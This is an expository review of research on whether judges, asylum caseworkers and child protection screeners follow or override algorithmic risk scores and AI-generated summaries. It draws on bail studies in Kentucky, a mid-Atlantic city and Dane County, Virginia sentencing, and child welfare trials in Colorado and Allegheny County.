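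When a form or summary leaves out facts, it is hard to tell whether professionals still use their discretion. None of the decision-makers the Home Office interviewed thought the AI summaries had influenced them, but people can't report the effect of facts they never saw. A better test would give some caseworkers the full file and others the file with an unscreened summary, then compare their decisions on the same cases. Someone could also read the full files and list what the summaries left out.

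Human colleagues summarize selectively too. The Kentucky pretrial officer who telephoned the judge chose which details of the police report to read aloud. But a judge can ask an officer what else the report contained. A model's omissions, like a system designer's mistakes, could also affect files across the whole agency.

The design of the tool can reduce this problem. A March 2026 legal opinion, described by the Electronic Immigration Network, criticizes the asylum tools for creating new text when they could have indexed the existing evidence. An index can also miss a page, but it directs the reader to the original words.

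### Time for clients and buried facts

Supporters of these tools reply that without them, professionals seldom work from a complete record that they have read carefully. In the British Association of Social Workers' *AI note taking*, a practitioner describes leaving visits with a half-legible notebook and later trying to recall the details in bed. Coram notes that social workers traditionally write little during visits because they want to maintain a personal connection. A recording lets them pay attention to the family and may preserve a remark they would have forgotten.

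The time savings on paperwork are fairly well supported, at least in pilots, but it is less clear that clients get the extra time. The hours that Somerset's staff reported saving could go to families or to additional cases. According to the Open Rights Group's analysis, the Home Office made about 42 percent fewer initial asylum decisions per month after April 2026 than a year earlier. This shows that faster reading need not produce faster decisions overall, though it doesn't show that the summaries slowed anyone down, since many other things affect the number of decisions.

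Language models could also help caseworkers find facts buried in long files. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, tested this at a large Canadian child welfare agency that worried about keeping families in the system too long. They used a language model to identify case notes relevant to the goals in a family's service plan, such as a parent learning to control his anger, and compared its answers with labels people had assigned. The model showed potential for signaling progress or a departure from the plan, but it failed to detect developments that required social work judgment to recognize, which were the ones practitioners most wanted help with. The researchers used Llama 3.1, a model from 2024, and newer models may do better.

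## Do judges follow risk scores, and are they right when they do not?

Court records usually show when a judge departs from a risk score, so researchers know much more about these overrides than about facts missing from a summary. American judges often override the scores. Kentucky and Virginia both attached advice to risk scores, hoping to lock up fewer low-risk people, and judges in both states rejected much of that advice. It is harder to tell whether they were right, and two careful studies of bail decisions seem to give opposite answers.

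### Kentucky after 2011

Kentucky's 2011 law made release without money bail the default and made the risk assessment a mandatory part of the bail decision. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a brief for the American Constitution Society, compared release rates before and after the law. Before it, 63 percent of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants got out of jail before trial. If judges had always followed the recommendation, all of them would have got out, an increase of 37 percentage points. The rate rose by 4 points, to 67 percent, and within a couple of years it had fallen below its old level.

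The median judge granted release without money bail to 37 percent of these defendants, overriding the default about two-thirds of the time. Some judges granted it to more than 70 percent and others to almost nobody. A defendant's chance of release without money bail therefore depended heavily on which judge took the pretrial officer's call.

These figures can seem to conflict with Albright's because the two analyses measure different things. Albright found that, in cases near the cut-off, a lenient recommendation made lenient bail terms 30 to 40 percent more common, perhaps because it changed the consequences a judge could face for setting them. The 63 and 67 percent figures cover all low-risk and moderate-risk defendants and count releases rather than bail terms. Some defendants would have paid their bail, so a judge who drops the money condition for them saves them the expense without changing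 the release rate.

Comparing release rates over time also can't isolate the law's effect. Kentucky replaced its scoring tool in July 2013, for example, and other conditions may have changed too. The evidence that the law achieved little is therefore stronger than the evidence for any explanation of why the early gain disappeared.

Elsewhere, releases did increase after reforms that included a risk tool. New Jersey's jail population fell steeply after the state overhauled its bail system. Stevenson and Doleac point out that New Jersey's governor appoints its judges and that two successive governors championed the reform, while Kentucky's judges have to win elections. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* found that courts in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, released more defendants without an increase in missed court dates or new criminal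 charges. Both places changed other policies at the same time, so these results can't be attributed to the tool alone.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia used risk scores at sentencing. The state had begun to require people convicted of felonies to serve at least 85 percent of their sentences, and the legislature, worried about crowded prisons, asked the state's sentencing commission for a tool to identify the 25 percent of nonviolent offenders with the lowest risk. Judges could then divert them to probation, community sanctions or a shorter stay in jail. Courts across the state adopted the tool in 2002. It covered drug, larceny and fraud cases in which the sentencing guidelines called for prison or jail and the defendant had no violent conviction.

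The scores probably influenced judges, even though the overall diversion rate only fell from 34 to 33 percent. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants whose scores fell just on either side of the cut-off for diversion. These defendants are much alike, so a jump in outcomes at the cut-off probably comes from the recommendation. Those who just qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. But judges diverted fewer than half of the people for whom the tool recommended it.

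Stevenson and Doleac estimated the net effect by comparing changes over time among defendants the tool covered with changes among those it did not. Overall incarceration and sentence length stayed the same for nonviolent offenders, but people with low scores served less time and people with high scores served more. If the scores had improved judges' assessment of risk, this shift should have reduced reoffending, because the same number of cells would have held riskier people. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

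The limits of prediction are a more plausible explanation than prison making people more likely to offend later. Even under ideal conditions, statistical models explained less than 3 percent of the variation in who reoffended, although the official score did sort many defendants correctly by risk. If prison increased later offending, that would cancel the benefit of holding riskier people, but in the Virginia data incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing.

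Virginia's judges also limited what the tool could achieve because they were often lenient with young defendants, who tend to score high because age is one of the strongest predictors of crime. The tool still made young defendants worse off. Relative to older defendants, their probability of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points and their sentences lengthened by 12 percent. Stevenson and Doleac's simulation suggests that if judges had followed every recommendation, these relative increases would have been 15 percentage points and 53 percent. By overriding the tool, judges prevented roughly three-quarters of each increase.

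Across the state, the tool had no detectable effect on racial disparities, though the estimates can't exclude a moderate increase in sentence length for Black defendants. But disparities grew in the courts where judges responded most to the tool, for two reasons. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores.

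A separate tool for sex offenders could only raise the upper end of the recommended sentence, and defendants just above its cut-off received sentences 34 percent longer than those just below. Yet sentences for sex offenders as a whole became shorter, which nobody had intended, because judges gave less time to people with low scores. Judges told the researchers in interviews that they face larger consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for holding someone who would not have. A low score may have given them some political protection. If so, judges can use a score for their own ends even when they are not following its advice.

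Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the wider research, nearly all of it American, and concluded that risk tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges in these courtrooms have kept their authority and still habitually use it, but none of this research measures whether their skill has changed.

### Why it is hard to grade an override

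A judge who overrides a score may have noticed something that the tool lacks. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish three kinds of information behind a judge's prediction: recorded data that the tool also uses, such as age and past convictions; useful private information, such as an expression of remorse; and noise, such as the judge's tiredness or a defendant's manner in court. An override based on remorse may improve on the score, but one based on tiredness will not, and a court file seldom shows which kind of information led to the override.

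One way to test whether judges are right to depart from risk scores is to check how defendants behaved afterwards. At the bail stage, misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends. Only released defendants can commit it, so the test misses needless detentions, including those in Kentucky. Researchers call this the selection problem, or the problem of selective labels.

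An invented example shows how missing outcomes for jailed defendants interfere with a comparison between a judge and an algorithm. A judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of the 80 miss court or are arrested again, a misconduct rate of 15 percent. An algorithm that also had to release 80 people would choose those with the lowest risk scores. The judge released 70 of these, so their behavior is on record, but she jailed the other ten. If she jailed them because she correctly saw danger, and researchers leave them out, the remaining 70 will be better behaved than the full 80 would have been, and the algorithm will look better than it is.

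Misconduct rates are also an unfair way to compare decision-makers who release different shares of defendants. A judge who releases only the safest half of her defendants should have a low misconduct rate even if she has no special skill. A more lenient judge may predict risk just as well but have a higher rate because she releases riskier defendants.

### Sixty-two judges against an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) addresses both difficulties using bail records from a large mid-Atlantic city. The records cover 37,855 cases decided by 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. For each case, the judge received a report with a recommendation and two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. A new-arrest score of 6 led to a recommendation to detain, which applied to about 16 percent of cases. The report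 also contained private information, including details of the charge, the defendant's address and any warning from the pretrial officer.

Judges usually decided from this report before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes. They overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain. The advice still influenced them, since release rates dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detain.

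For each judge, the researchers calculated a single difference:

Δ = (misconduct rate among the people the judge released) − (misconduct rate among the people the algorithm would have released, at the same release rate)

A positive Δ means that the judge's overrides led to more misconduct than following the algorithm's ranking would have. A judge who ranks defendants as the algorithm does gets a Δ of zero, even if the judge is stricter or more lenient than the algorithm's designers. Δ therefore reflects only disagreement about which defendants are riskier, not about how much risk to accept.

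In the invented example, the judge's misconduct rate was 15 percent. If 10 of the 80 people the algorithm would release would have missed court or faced a new arrest, the algorithm's rate would be 12.5 percent and Δ would be 2.5 percentage points. To calculate the algorithm's rate, researchers have to estimate how the ten jailed defendants would have behaved.

The court staffed its bail hearings in rotation, so which judge a defendant got was close to random among people arrested at the same time and place. Each judge therefore saw a similar mix of defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, and their records show how that whole group behaves when free, including the kind of defendant a stricter judge would have jailed.

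Where no judge had released everyone in a group, Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released. They then extended a line through the points to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone were released. The estimate was 13.8 percent for defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing and 14.7 percent for all defendants. They repeated the procedure at many cut-offs to find the algorithm's expected misconduct rate at every release rate found among the judges.

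In this comparison, the overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent, at the judges' own release rates. The researchers estimate that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of all the judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random.

The comparison with chance is the least certain of these results. Its standard error is 14 percentage points, so the true share of judges who did worse than random could plausibly be as low as 42 percent. The 90 percent figure is more certain, because it stayed at 87 percent or more when the researchers extended their line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about everyone else. A more sophisticated algorithm that they trained on the same inputs beat 95 percent of the judges.

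People whom the judges released had a misconduct rate of 15.9 percent, higher than the 14.7 percent the researchers would expect if the city released everybody. This suggests that the people in jail were, on average, no more likely to misbehave than the people released, so detaining them did little for safety. Releasing everybody would still increase total misconduct, from about 13 cases per 100 people arrested to nearly 15, because the judges released only 83 percent of defendants.

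### What set the best judges apart

The judges who outperformed the algorithm overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants with similar scores and records. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among these judges. No other background factor predicted who outperformed the algorithm, including years of experience, political affiliation, sex, race and having a legal education.

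The judges differed mostly in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. Angelova and colleagues trained one model to imitate the stronger judges' decisions and another to imitate the weaker judges', using only the recorded data. The two models performed almost identically. The stronger judges did better than their model, which suggests that the additional information helped them. The weaker judges did worse than theirs, so whatever they added to the recorded data made their decisions less accurate.

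Weaker judges were less willing to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though neither fact predicted risk well. They were more willing than the stronger judges to release people with aggravating factors that did predict misconduct. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the weaker ones reported giving more weight to race, while the stronger ones reported giving more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

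Weaker judges also became less likely to release defendants after hearing the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent felony while on pretrial release. Their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the stronger judges' rate didn't change significantly. The case had almost no bearing on the next defendants, and a different judge had usually released the person arrested. Most of the additional detentions were of people the algorithm rated low-risk, and misconduct did not fall detectably.

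The researchers attribute these results to differences in predictive skill, but the conditions judges set for release may also have contributed. Stronger judges were about 13 percentage points more likely than weaker judges to order pretrial supervision and 9 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions, such as treatment. Weaker judges relied more on money bail. If supervision or treatment helped people stay out of trouble, some judges would beat the algorithm without predicting any better than it does. That would still support their discretion, since the algorithm was designed only to sort people.

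Identifying the best tenth of judges is also difficult, because the estimates for individuals are noisy. Performance was fairly stable over time, however. A judge whose estimated misconduct rate was 1 percentage point above the algorithm's in the first half of the data was, on average, 0.69 points above it in the second half. A court could use such records to give judges feedback, but they are weaker evidence for deciding which judges may override the algorithm.

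### The Dane County trial

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly assigned first hearings to be decided with or without the Public Safety Assessment. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a judicial officer called a commissioner saw its results in half of the hearings. The commissioner chose between cash bail and a "signature bond", which lets a defendant go home without paying. The assessment included a recommendation for one or the other.

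*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyzes interim data on 1,891 first arrests and counts two kinds of error. A false negative is a signature bond for someone who then misses court or is arrested again. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would have attended court and avoided a new arrest on a signature bond.

False positives cannot be identified in any single case, for the reason already given, but randomization shows whether the tool changed their number. Both halves of the trial should contain the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. If fewer of these people receive signature bonds when the tool is present, more of them must have received cash bail needlessly.

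The tool made no significant difference to either kind of error. It did affect individual decisions. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in about 70 percent of cases when the judge had not seen it and about 75 percent when the judge had. But the overall use of cash bail hardly changed. Counts in a 2024 version of the paper by Ben-Michael and colleagues imply a rate of 25 percent without the tool and 26 percent with it. As in Virginia, the score led the judge to treat some defendants more leniently and others less so.

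The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the tool's recommendation had replaced the judge's decision. No defendant's case was decided that way in the trial, so the researchers could calculate only a range of possible results. Everywhere in that range, following the tool alone would have led to more needless cash bail than the judge imposed, without significantly fewer failures to impose cash bail when it was needed. The difference in needless bail was particularly large for non-white defendants.

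They gave Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, only the facts the risk tool used, and it too was harsher than the judge. They did not test what a newer model could do with the police report and the rest of the file.

The trial's final report covers more cases and follows them for two years. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) summarize it in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* and report the same modest influence on decisions. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of new crime, 45 percent received a signature bond when the tool was available and 58 percent when it was not. Yet the tool did not significantly change new crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial disparities. New crime occurred in 28 percent of cases with the tool and 27 percent without it.

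Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The tool did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County, where the rate of missed court dates rose only modestly from the lowest scores to the highest. Cash bail may also have done little to change behavior. By their estimate, only about 5 percent of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. For everyone else, even a perfect prediction would not have made the bail decision more effective.

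### Why the two studies disagree

| | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County |
|---|---|---|
| Cases analyzed | 37,855 | 1,891 |
| Decision-makers | 62 judges | Treated as one judge |
| What was close to random | Which judge heard the case | Whether the judge saw the tool |
| Choice | Release or detention | Signature bond or cash bail |
| Misconduct | Missed court and new arrest combined | Missed court, new crime and new violent crime separately |
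| Release rate when comparing judge and tool | Held equal | Tool harsher than judge |
| Judge compared with the tool alone | 90 percent of judges did worse | Judge made fewer needless cash bail decisions |

Part of the disagreement arises because the studies address different questions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish research that compares a tool with a judge from research on how judges use a tool. The finding that the assessment did not help Dane County's judge belongs to the second group. The mid-Atlantic study does not contradict it, because that study had no judges working without a tool. A tool can predict better than most judges and still fail to improve their decisions if they override it in the wrong cases.

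The results conflict only over what would happen if the tool decided alone, and the release rate matters most to that question. Angelova and colleagues had the algorithm release exactly as many people as each judge. In Dane County, the researchers used the tool's recommendations unchanged, which called for cash bail in about 36 percent of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25 percent. A system that requires bail from so many more people will usually require it needlessly more often, however well it ranks them by risk. The Dane County result may therefore reflect where local officials set the cut-off, and it doesn't show that the judge was better at telling risky people from safe ones.

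The effect is strongest for violent crime, which occurred in only 5 percent of cases. If each needless cash bail counts as an error, a rule that imposes cash bail on 36 percent of defendants to prevent such a rare event will make many errors.

How bad such an error is depends on the weight given to it. Ben-Michael and colleagues write the total cost of a way of deciding as

cost = (share of false negatives) + ℓ × (share of false positives)

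where ℓ is the harm of one needless cash bail relative to the harm of one mistaken release. If ℓ is 1, the two are equally bad. For missed court dates, the data favored the judge over the tool when ℓ was 1.63 or more. For new violent crime, they favored the judge from 0.35 upward. Below those values the data could not settle the matter, and at no value between 0.01 and 100 did they favor the tool. Someone who thinks a new violent crime ten times as bad as a needless cash bail would set ℓ at 0.1, where the trial gives no answer.

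The number of decision-makers is another possible reason. Ben-Michael and colleagues treat the decision-maker as a single judge, although Danser and colleagues refer to commissioners in the plural. If one in ten judges can beat an algorithm, a small court may happen to have one of them. A result from 62 judges is a better guide to what a typical judge would do, at least in that city.

The tools also differed in quality. The mid-Atlantic city had built its own, tested it on local defendants and updated it several times, and its scores tracked misconduct nearly as well as a modern machine-learning model. Dane County used the widely shared Public Safety Assessment, which seems to have worked poorly there. In a review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, six pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a common accuracy measure where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. A good tool could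 therefore beat most judges, while a bad one might add nothing.

The choice of outcome probably explains less. Angelova and colleagues repeated their analysis separately for missed court dates, new arrests and new violent arrests, and got similar results. When they weighted each type of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

The mid-Atlantic study is better evidence of how well judges rank defendants by risk, and its findings are unfavorable to most judges. The Dane County trial better shows what happens when a court introduces a particular tool with a particular cut-off. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe their results as an illustration of their method, pending a final analysis, so it would be unwise to base a general defense of judicial discretion on them.

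### Is sparing the young a mistake?

Both bail studies evaluate judges by how well they sort defendants by risk of future misconduct. Sentences have purposes other than preventing crime, so Virginia judges' leniency toward young defendants isn't necessarily an error. It looks like one by the bail studies' standard because the young reoffend more. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they regard young people as less to blame, and the Virginia score didn't measure blame. A judge who gave a 20-year-old probation despite a high score may have agreed with the prediction and thought it insufficient grounds for prison.

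*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) treats the choice of what to predict as a value judgment. It also cites the Virginia evidence that judges considered factors beyond the risk of reoffending even when they had a risk score. On this view, a commission that scores people only on reoffending has chosen which purpose of punishment to quantify, and judges may reasonably consider the others.

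The argument is weaker for bail. In the mid-Atlantic city, the law allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so they could not lawfully release a risky teenager out of sympathy. Sympathy for the young also does not seem to explain the judges' poor results there. When Angelova and colleagues analyzed defendants separately by age, race, education and seriousness of the charge, they found that in each group at least 74 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm.

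Stevenson and Doleac suspect that judges in many places are reluctant to jail teenagers and young adults before trial, whether or not the law allows such leniency. If so, earlier research may have overstated both the judges' errors and the benefits of replacing them. In a simulation they cite by Kleinberg and colleagues, an algorithm cut pretrial crime by up to 24 percent without increasing the jail population. Part of that reduction might require jailing young people whom judges had deliberately chosen to release.

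Leniency toward young defendants can harm other people even when it is legitimate. In Virginia, incarceration reduced reoffending, so some people were presumably victims of crimes that a longer sentence would have prevented. A legal system may accept that harm to treat young people as less culpable, but it can't do so knowingly unless someone measures it.

A judge may spare a young man prison because she wrongly believes he is unlikely to reoffend, and a risk score could correct that error. But if she knows the risk and thinks prison would be unjust, a more accurate score should not change her mind. Sentencing records look the same in both cases, so courts could learn more by asking judges who override a score whether they dispute the prediction or reject the action attached to it.

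A legislature that shares the judges' view of youth could also change the recommendation without changing the score, for instance by setting a more generous cut-off for defendants under 23. Young defendants would then depend less on getting a sympathetic judge. This matters in a state where judges were more likely to overlook a high score when the defendant was white.

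## What do child protection workers do with a risk score?

The people who screen reports about children usually see a risk score without a recommended action. They also know what the caller has just said, which the score may leave out. A worker who closes a high-scoring report may therefore agree that the family has a troubling history and still think the new report doesn't justify a visit. This makes it harder than in a bail court to tell whether a worker used the score or ignored it, but researchers have studied the question by filming screening meetings, running a randomized trial and examining a period when one county's scores were wrong.

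### From a phone call to a number

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a hotline worker takes the call, gathers information about the family and recommends whether to investigate. The worker then runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the county introduced in August 2016, and passes the report to a supervisor for the final decision. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, describe how the first version, in use until November 2018, produced its score:

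- One model estimated the chance that somebody would report the child again within two years if the county screened the report out.
- A second model estimated the chance that the county would place the child in foster care within two years if it screened the report in.
- The tool converted each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and displayed only the highest one, across both models and all the children in the report.

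If one child scored 9 and 12 and a sibling scored 15 and 17, the worker saw 17, the highest of the four scores. A foster care score of 18 or more also produced a "mandatory screen-in" flag, but a supervisor could still approve closing the report.

The models used the family's past contact with child protection, along with demographic, criminal justice, behavioral health and public assistance records. Several Colorado counties use related tools that predict only removal from home and ignore the new allegation. Their scores rank children against one another, so a child with a high score can have a fairly low probability of removal. In one of these counties, a score of 15 meant a 14 percent chance of removal within two years, and a score of 20 meant 48 percent (Grimon and Mills, 2026, *Better Together?*). The screen displayed these percentages, but workers seem to have discussed only the score.

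### Why removal is a contested stand-in for harm

The agency itself decides whether to remove a child from home, so a tool that predicts removal can repeat the agency's past mistakes and biases. Critics cited by Cheng and colleagues object that such tools don't predict actual abuse or neglect.

The developers chose removal because it is one of the firmer signs of serious concern in an agency's own data. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, add that removal follows a fuller inquiry than a screening team can manage in 15 minutes, so a prediction of it may reflect facts and legal standards that the team has no time to consider. (Vaithianathan led the development of these tools.)

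Hospital records provide a check on the score that doesn't depend on the agency. Grimon and Mills found that, among children whose screeners weren't shown the score, those with higher scores later had more hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment. The score therefore contains information about harm, but two children in equal danger can get different scores if one family has a longer file.

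The score also doesn't measure whether a report meets the legal standard for an investigation. In Colorado, an agency must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the child has no history and a low score. It cannot investigate a new report about a child with a high score if the report doesn't describe abuse or neglect as state law defines them.

### What teams said when the score appeared

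In Douglas County, Colorado, groups of caseworkers screen reports together. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyzes transcripts of 41 videotaped meetings that covered 207 reports. The county had randomly chosen which teams could see the risk score. Teams spent about 12 minutes on each report. They read the family's history and the new allegations, discussed them and reached an initial view. Teams with access to the score opened it only after that.

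Teams accepted a score that matched their view and moved on. One caseworker said that such a score "makes sense," and the researchers never saw anyone criticize a score that agreed with the team. Scores in the middle of the range gave teams little help in choosing whether to investigate a report or close it. One team that couldn't decide about a complex report opened the score, found an 8 and felt that it didn't help. Another caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me."

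Caseworkers engaged most with scores that contradicted them, usually to explain why the tool was wrong. They argued that it gave too much weight to old events and certain risk factors, or that it lacked context. In one case of suspected neglect, a team closed the report despite a score of 19. A caseworker pointed out that the boy had food, had soap to wash with, "even if it's small pieces," and had eventually got home from school. The transcript can't show whether the team or the score was closer to the truth.

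Some of these explanations were correct. For example, the tool did ignore injuries described in the new report. Others were guesses, since the caseworkers had three hours of training and little technical knowledge of the model. They made a game of predicting the score before opening it, and expected parents' criminal records to raise it, although the tool didn't use them. They also suspected that the tool gave alcohol too much weight, but couldn't check this.

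Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, a team had decided to close an ambiguous report of physical abuse. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker brought up the child's lacerations again and persuaded the others to reconsider. In the other, a team had closed an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. A score of 20 made a caseworker uncomfortable, so she or he alerted the colleagues handling that referral. Many of the teams had no score to respond to, so 2 out of 207 is not the rate at which high scores changed decisions.

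This looks like selective adherence, which means following a tool's advice mainly when it matches what one already believed. The caseworkers looked for weaknesses in the score only when it differed from their own view. But the county's procedure encouraged this, because the team received the score after forming a view. The recordings also come from one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the caseworkers knew researchers were watching.

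### A trial that counted hospital visits

Grimon and Mills tested whether access to a score made children safer. Their trial took place in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. A computer randomly selected the households for which screening teams could see scores, and each household kept its assignment if somebody reported it again. Teams of about five people read each report, checked for a score and then debated until they agreed. They didn't have to use the tool, but they recorded a score in their notes for at least 73 percent of the decisions where one was available.

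Injury-related hospital admissions were 21 percent lower among children whose teams had access to the tool. The rate was about 166 admissions per 1,000 children without the tool and about 34 per 1,000 lower with it. If the tool had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 7 times in 100, which is above the usual cutoff of 5 in 100 for statistical significance.

A broader index of harm narrowly met that standard. It combined injuries with five other hospital measures, including emergency admissions, avoidable emergency room visits and visits involving drugs. The tool reduced the index by 0.05 standard deviations. By comparison, children whom the county removed from home scored 0.46 standard deviations higher than those it did not. The share of children in the worst 1 percent of the index fell from about 1.5 percent to 0.6 percent, or roughly 20 children. Grimon and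 Mills had chosen the six measures before the trial, but they hadn't specified how to combine them or planned the analysis of the worst 1 percent. The evidence of benefit is encouraging, but results from one county aren't conclusive.

Teams with the tool screened in about 30 percent of the children for investigation, as did teams without it, and they didn't investigate high-scoring children more often. A researcher who measured only agreement with the score would have concluded that the tool had no effect. So the lack of a link between scores and decisions in Douglas County doesn't prove that the scores were useless there.

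Grimon and Mills think that teams using the tool chose different children to investigate. Random assignment should have made the two groups alike, but among children whose reports the teams closed, those screened with the tool later had somewhat fewer of the worrying hospital visits, a difference that is only marginally significant. The agency hadn't investigated these children, so the teams had probably become better at recognizing which reports they could safely close. In the families they visited, investigators who hadn't seen the scores found an injured child in about 11 percent of cases screened with the tool and 6 percent of those screened without it.

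When a score was available, the teams' notes were 4 percentage points more likely to mention custody arrangements or other children in the home, and 4 points more likely to use words about time, such as "prior," "new" or "immediate." The score condensed a long family history into a number, which may have helped by leaving teams more time to ask what had changed and who was now looking after the child. Nearly all the measured benefit came from complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

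The score itself may not have been essential, because Grimon and Mills can't rule out that any prompt to think about family history would have helped. But the tool was temporarily unavailable for 11 percent of the children assigned to it, and their outcomes resembled those of the group without scores.

The trial county's teams also saw the score before their debate, whereas the Douglas County teams saw it after reaching an initial view. This could explain why the trial county's workers seem to have used the score to direct their attention, while Douglas County's mostly explained it away. But the counties differed in other ways too, and neither study tested the effect of this order.

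### Could the tool have done as well alone?

The trial had no group in which the tool decided alone, partly because the law would not have allowed it, so Grimon and Mills simulated one. They took the children whose teams had no access to the tool, ranked them by score, and imagined an agency that investigated the top 30 percent, the same share that the teams had investigated.

Where the team and the imagined agency agreed, the hospital records already showed the outcome. If the team had investigated a child whom the agency would have passed over, the researchers assumed that the child would have done just as well without a visit, which favors the tool. For a child whom only the agency would have investigated, they estimated

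harm after a visit = max(*y* − *R*, *H*)

where *y* is the harm the child actually experienced, *R* is the assumed benefit of an investigation and *H* is the lowest possible level of harm. They repeated the calculation with different values of *R*, because nobody knows how much an investigation helps.

At realistic values of *R*, workers with the tool did better than this best case for the tool alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. These estimates of harm therefore do not establish the paper's conclusion that workers with the tool would outperform the tool alone. The result is still some evidence for keeping the workers, because the assumptions favored the tool.

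A second simulation tested whether the county should have required investigations above a certain score. Without the tool, children who scored 20 and whose reports the teams closed later suffered harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, so a mandatory rule might have helped some of them. With the tool, the figure was only about 0.1, which suggests the teams had already achieved most of the benefit a rule could have offered. Few children were in this group, and the difference also fell slightly short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

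The simulated agency did worst on equity. It would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the workers did alone, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm for those groups.

The trial provides much weaker evidence about Black children, because the sample included only 170. Teams without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other children with similar scores, while teams with the tool investigated both groups at comparable rates. Some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The county was also richer and whiter than the United States as a whole.

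Earlier drafts of the paper reported two results that the current version does not. The first was that access to the tool made workers slightly less likely to investigate high-scoring families, which some readers might have taken as resistance to the tool. Grimon and Mills traced this result to 544 children whose reports had gone to overflow meetings where nobody consulted the tool, and they now exclude those children. The second was a highly statistically significant reduction in disparities, which came from an error in how a statistical command handled the data. The current estimates still point toward smaller disparities in harm but are not statistically significant.

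### When Allegheny's scores were wrong

A software fault in Allegheny County created a rare natural experiment in how workers override risk scores. For more than a year after the county introduced its tool, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so a family with a long record could look like one with a short record. Most displayed scores were still correct or close to it. Nobody had told the workers that some scores were wrong, but they could hear the allegations and look up the accurate records. Researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen.

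In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that workers were more likely to depart from a score when it was wrong, particularly when it was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and around 30 percent of the others. Investigators then opened a case for services in more than half of the underestimated reports they looked into, compared with 15 percent of the others. The workers had apparently recognized families who needed help despite scores that understated the risk.

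Workers corrected scores that were too high less consistently. They were more willing to set aside the mandatory flag when it appeared by mistake, but they still investigated 57 percent of the reports with a mistaken flag, compared with 66 percent of all reports that displayed the flag.

In a later paper with almost the same title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, the same researchers, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, used the data to compare wrongly flagged reports with unflagged reports that had similar true scores. Workers seemed more likely to investigate the flagged reports, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. This would be automation bias, the tendency to accept a tool's output without enough checking. But the comparison included only 41 wrongly flagged reports, and the differences did not meet the researchers' standard for significance.

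The later paper also shows that the scoring errors were partly predictable from other facts about a case, so the underestimated reports may have differed in ways that workers would have noticed anyway. For example, a worker may have investigated because the caller sounded alarming, without suspecting that the score was wrong. The results still show that workers didn't simply follow the score.

Even so, the tool changed their decisions. Before its introduction, workers investigated 65 percent of the reports that would have been flagged and 61 percent of the rest. Afterwards, they investigated 77 percent and 49 percent. In the main statistical model, this change was concentrated in reports that qualified for a flag, and the link between the score and the decision did not otherwise strengthen. That resembles Albright's finding in Kentucky that the recommendation attached to a score influenced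 judges. But Allegheny's workers investigated high-risk reports just as often when the fault had hidden the flag, so the flag can't fully explain the change. Most of those reports still displayed fairly high scores, and the tool may also have made workers pay more attention to family history in general.

These workers had learned to read family records before the tool existed. Fogliato and colleagues ask whether people hired later would catch the same errors, but they can't tell from their data.

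### Do workers reduce racial disparities?
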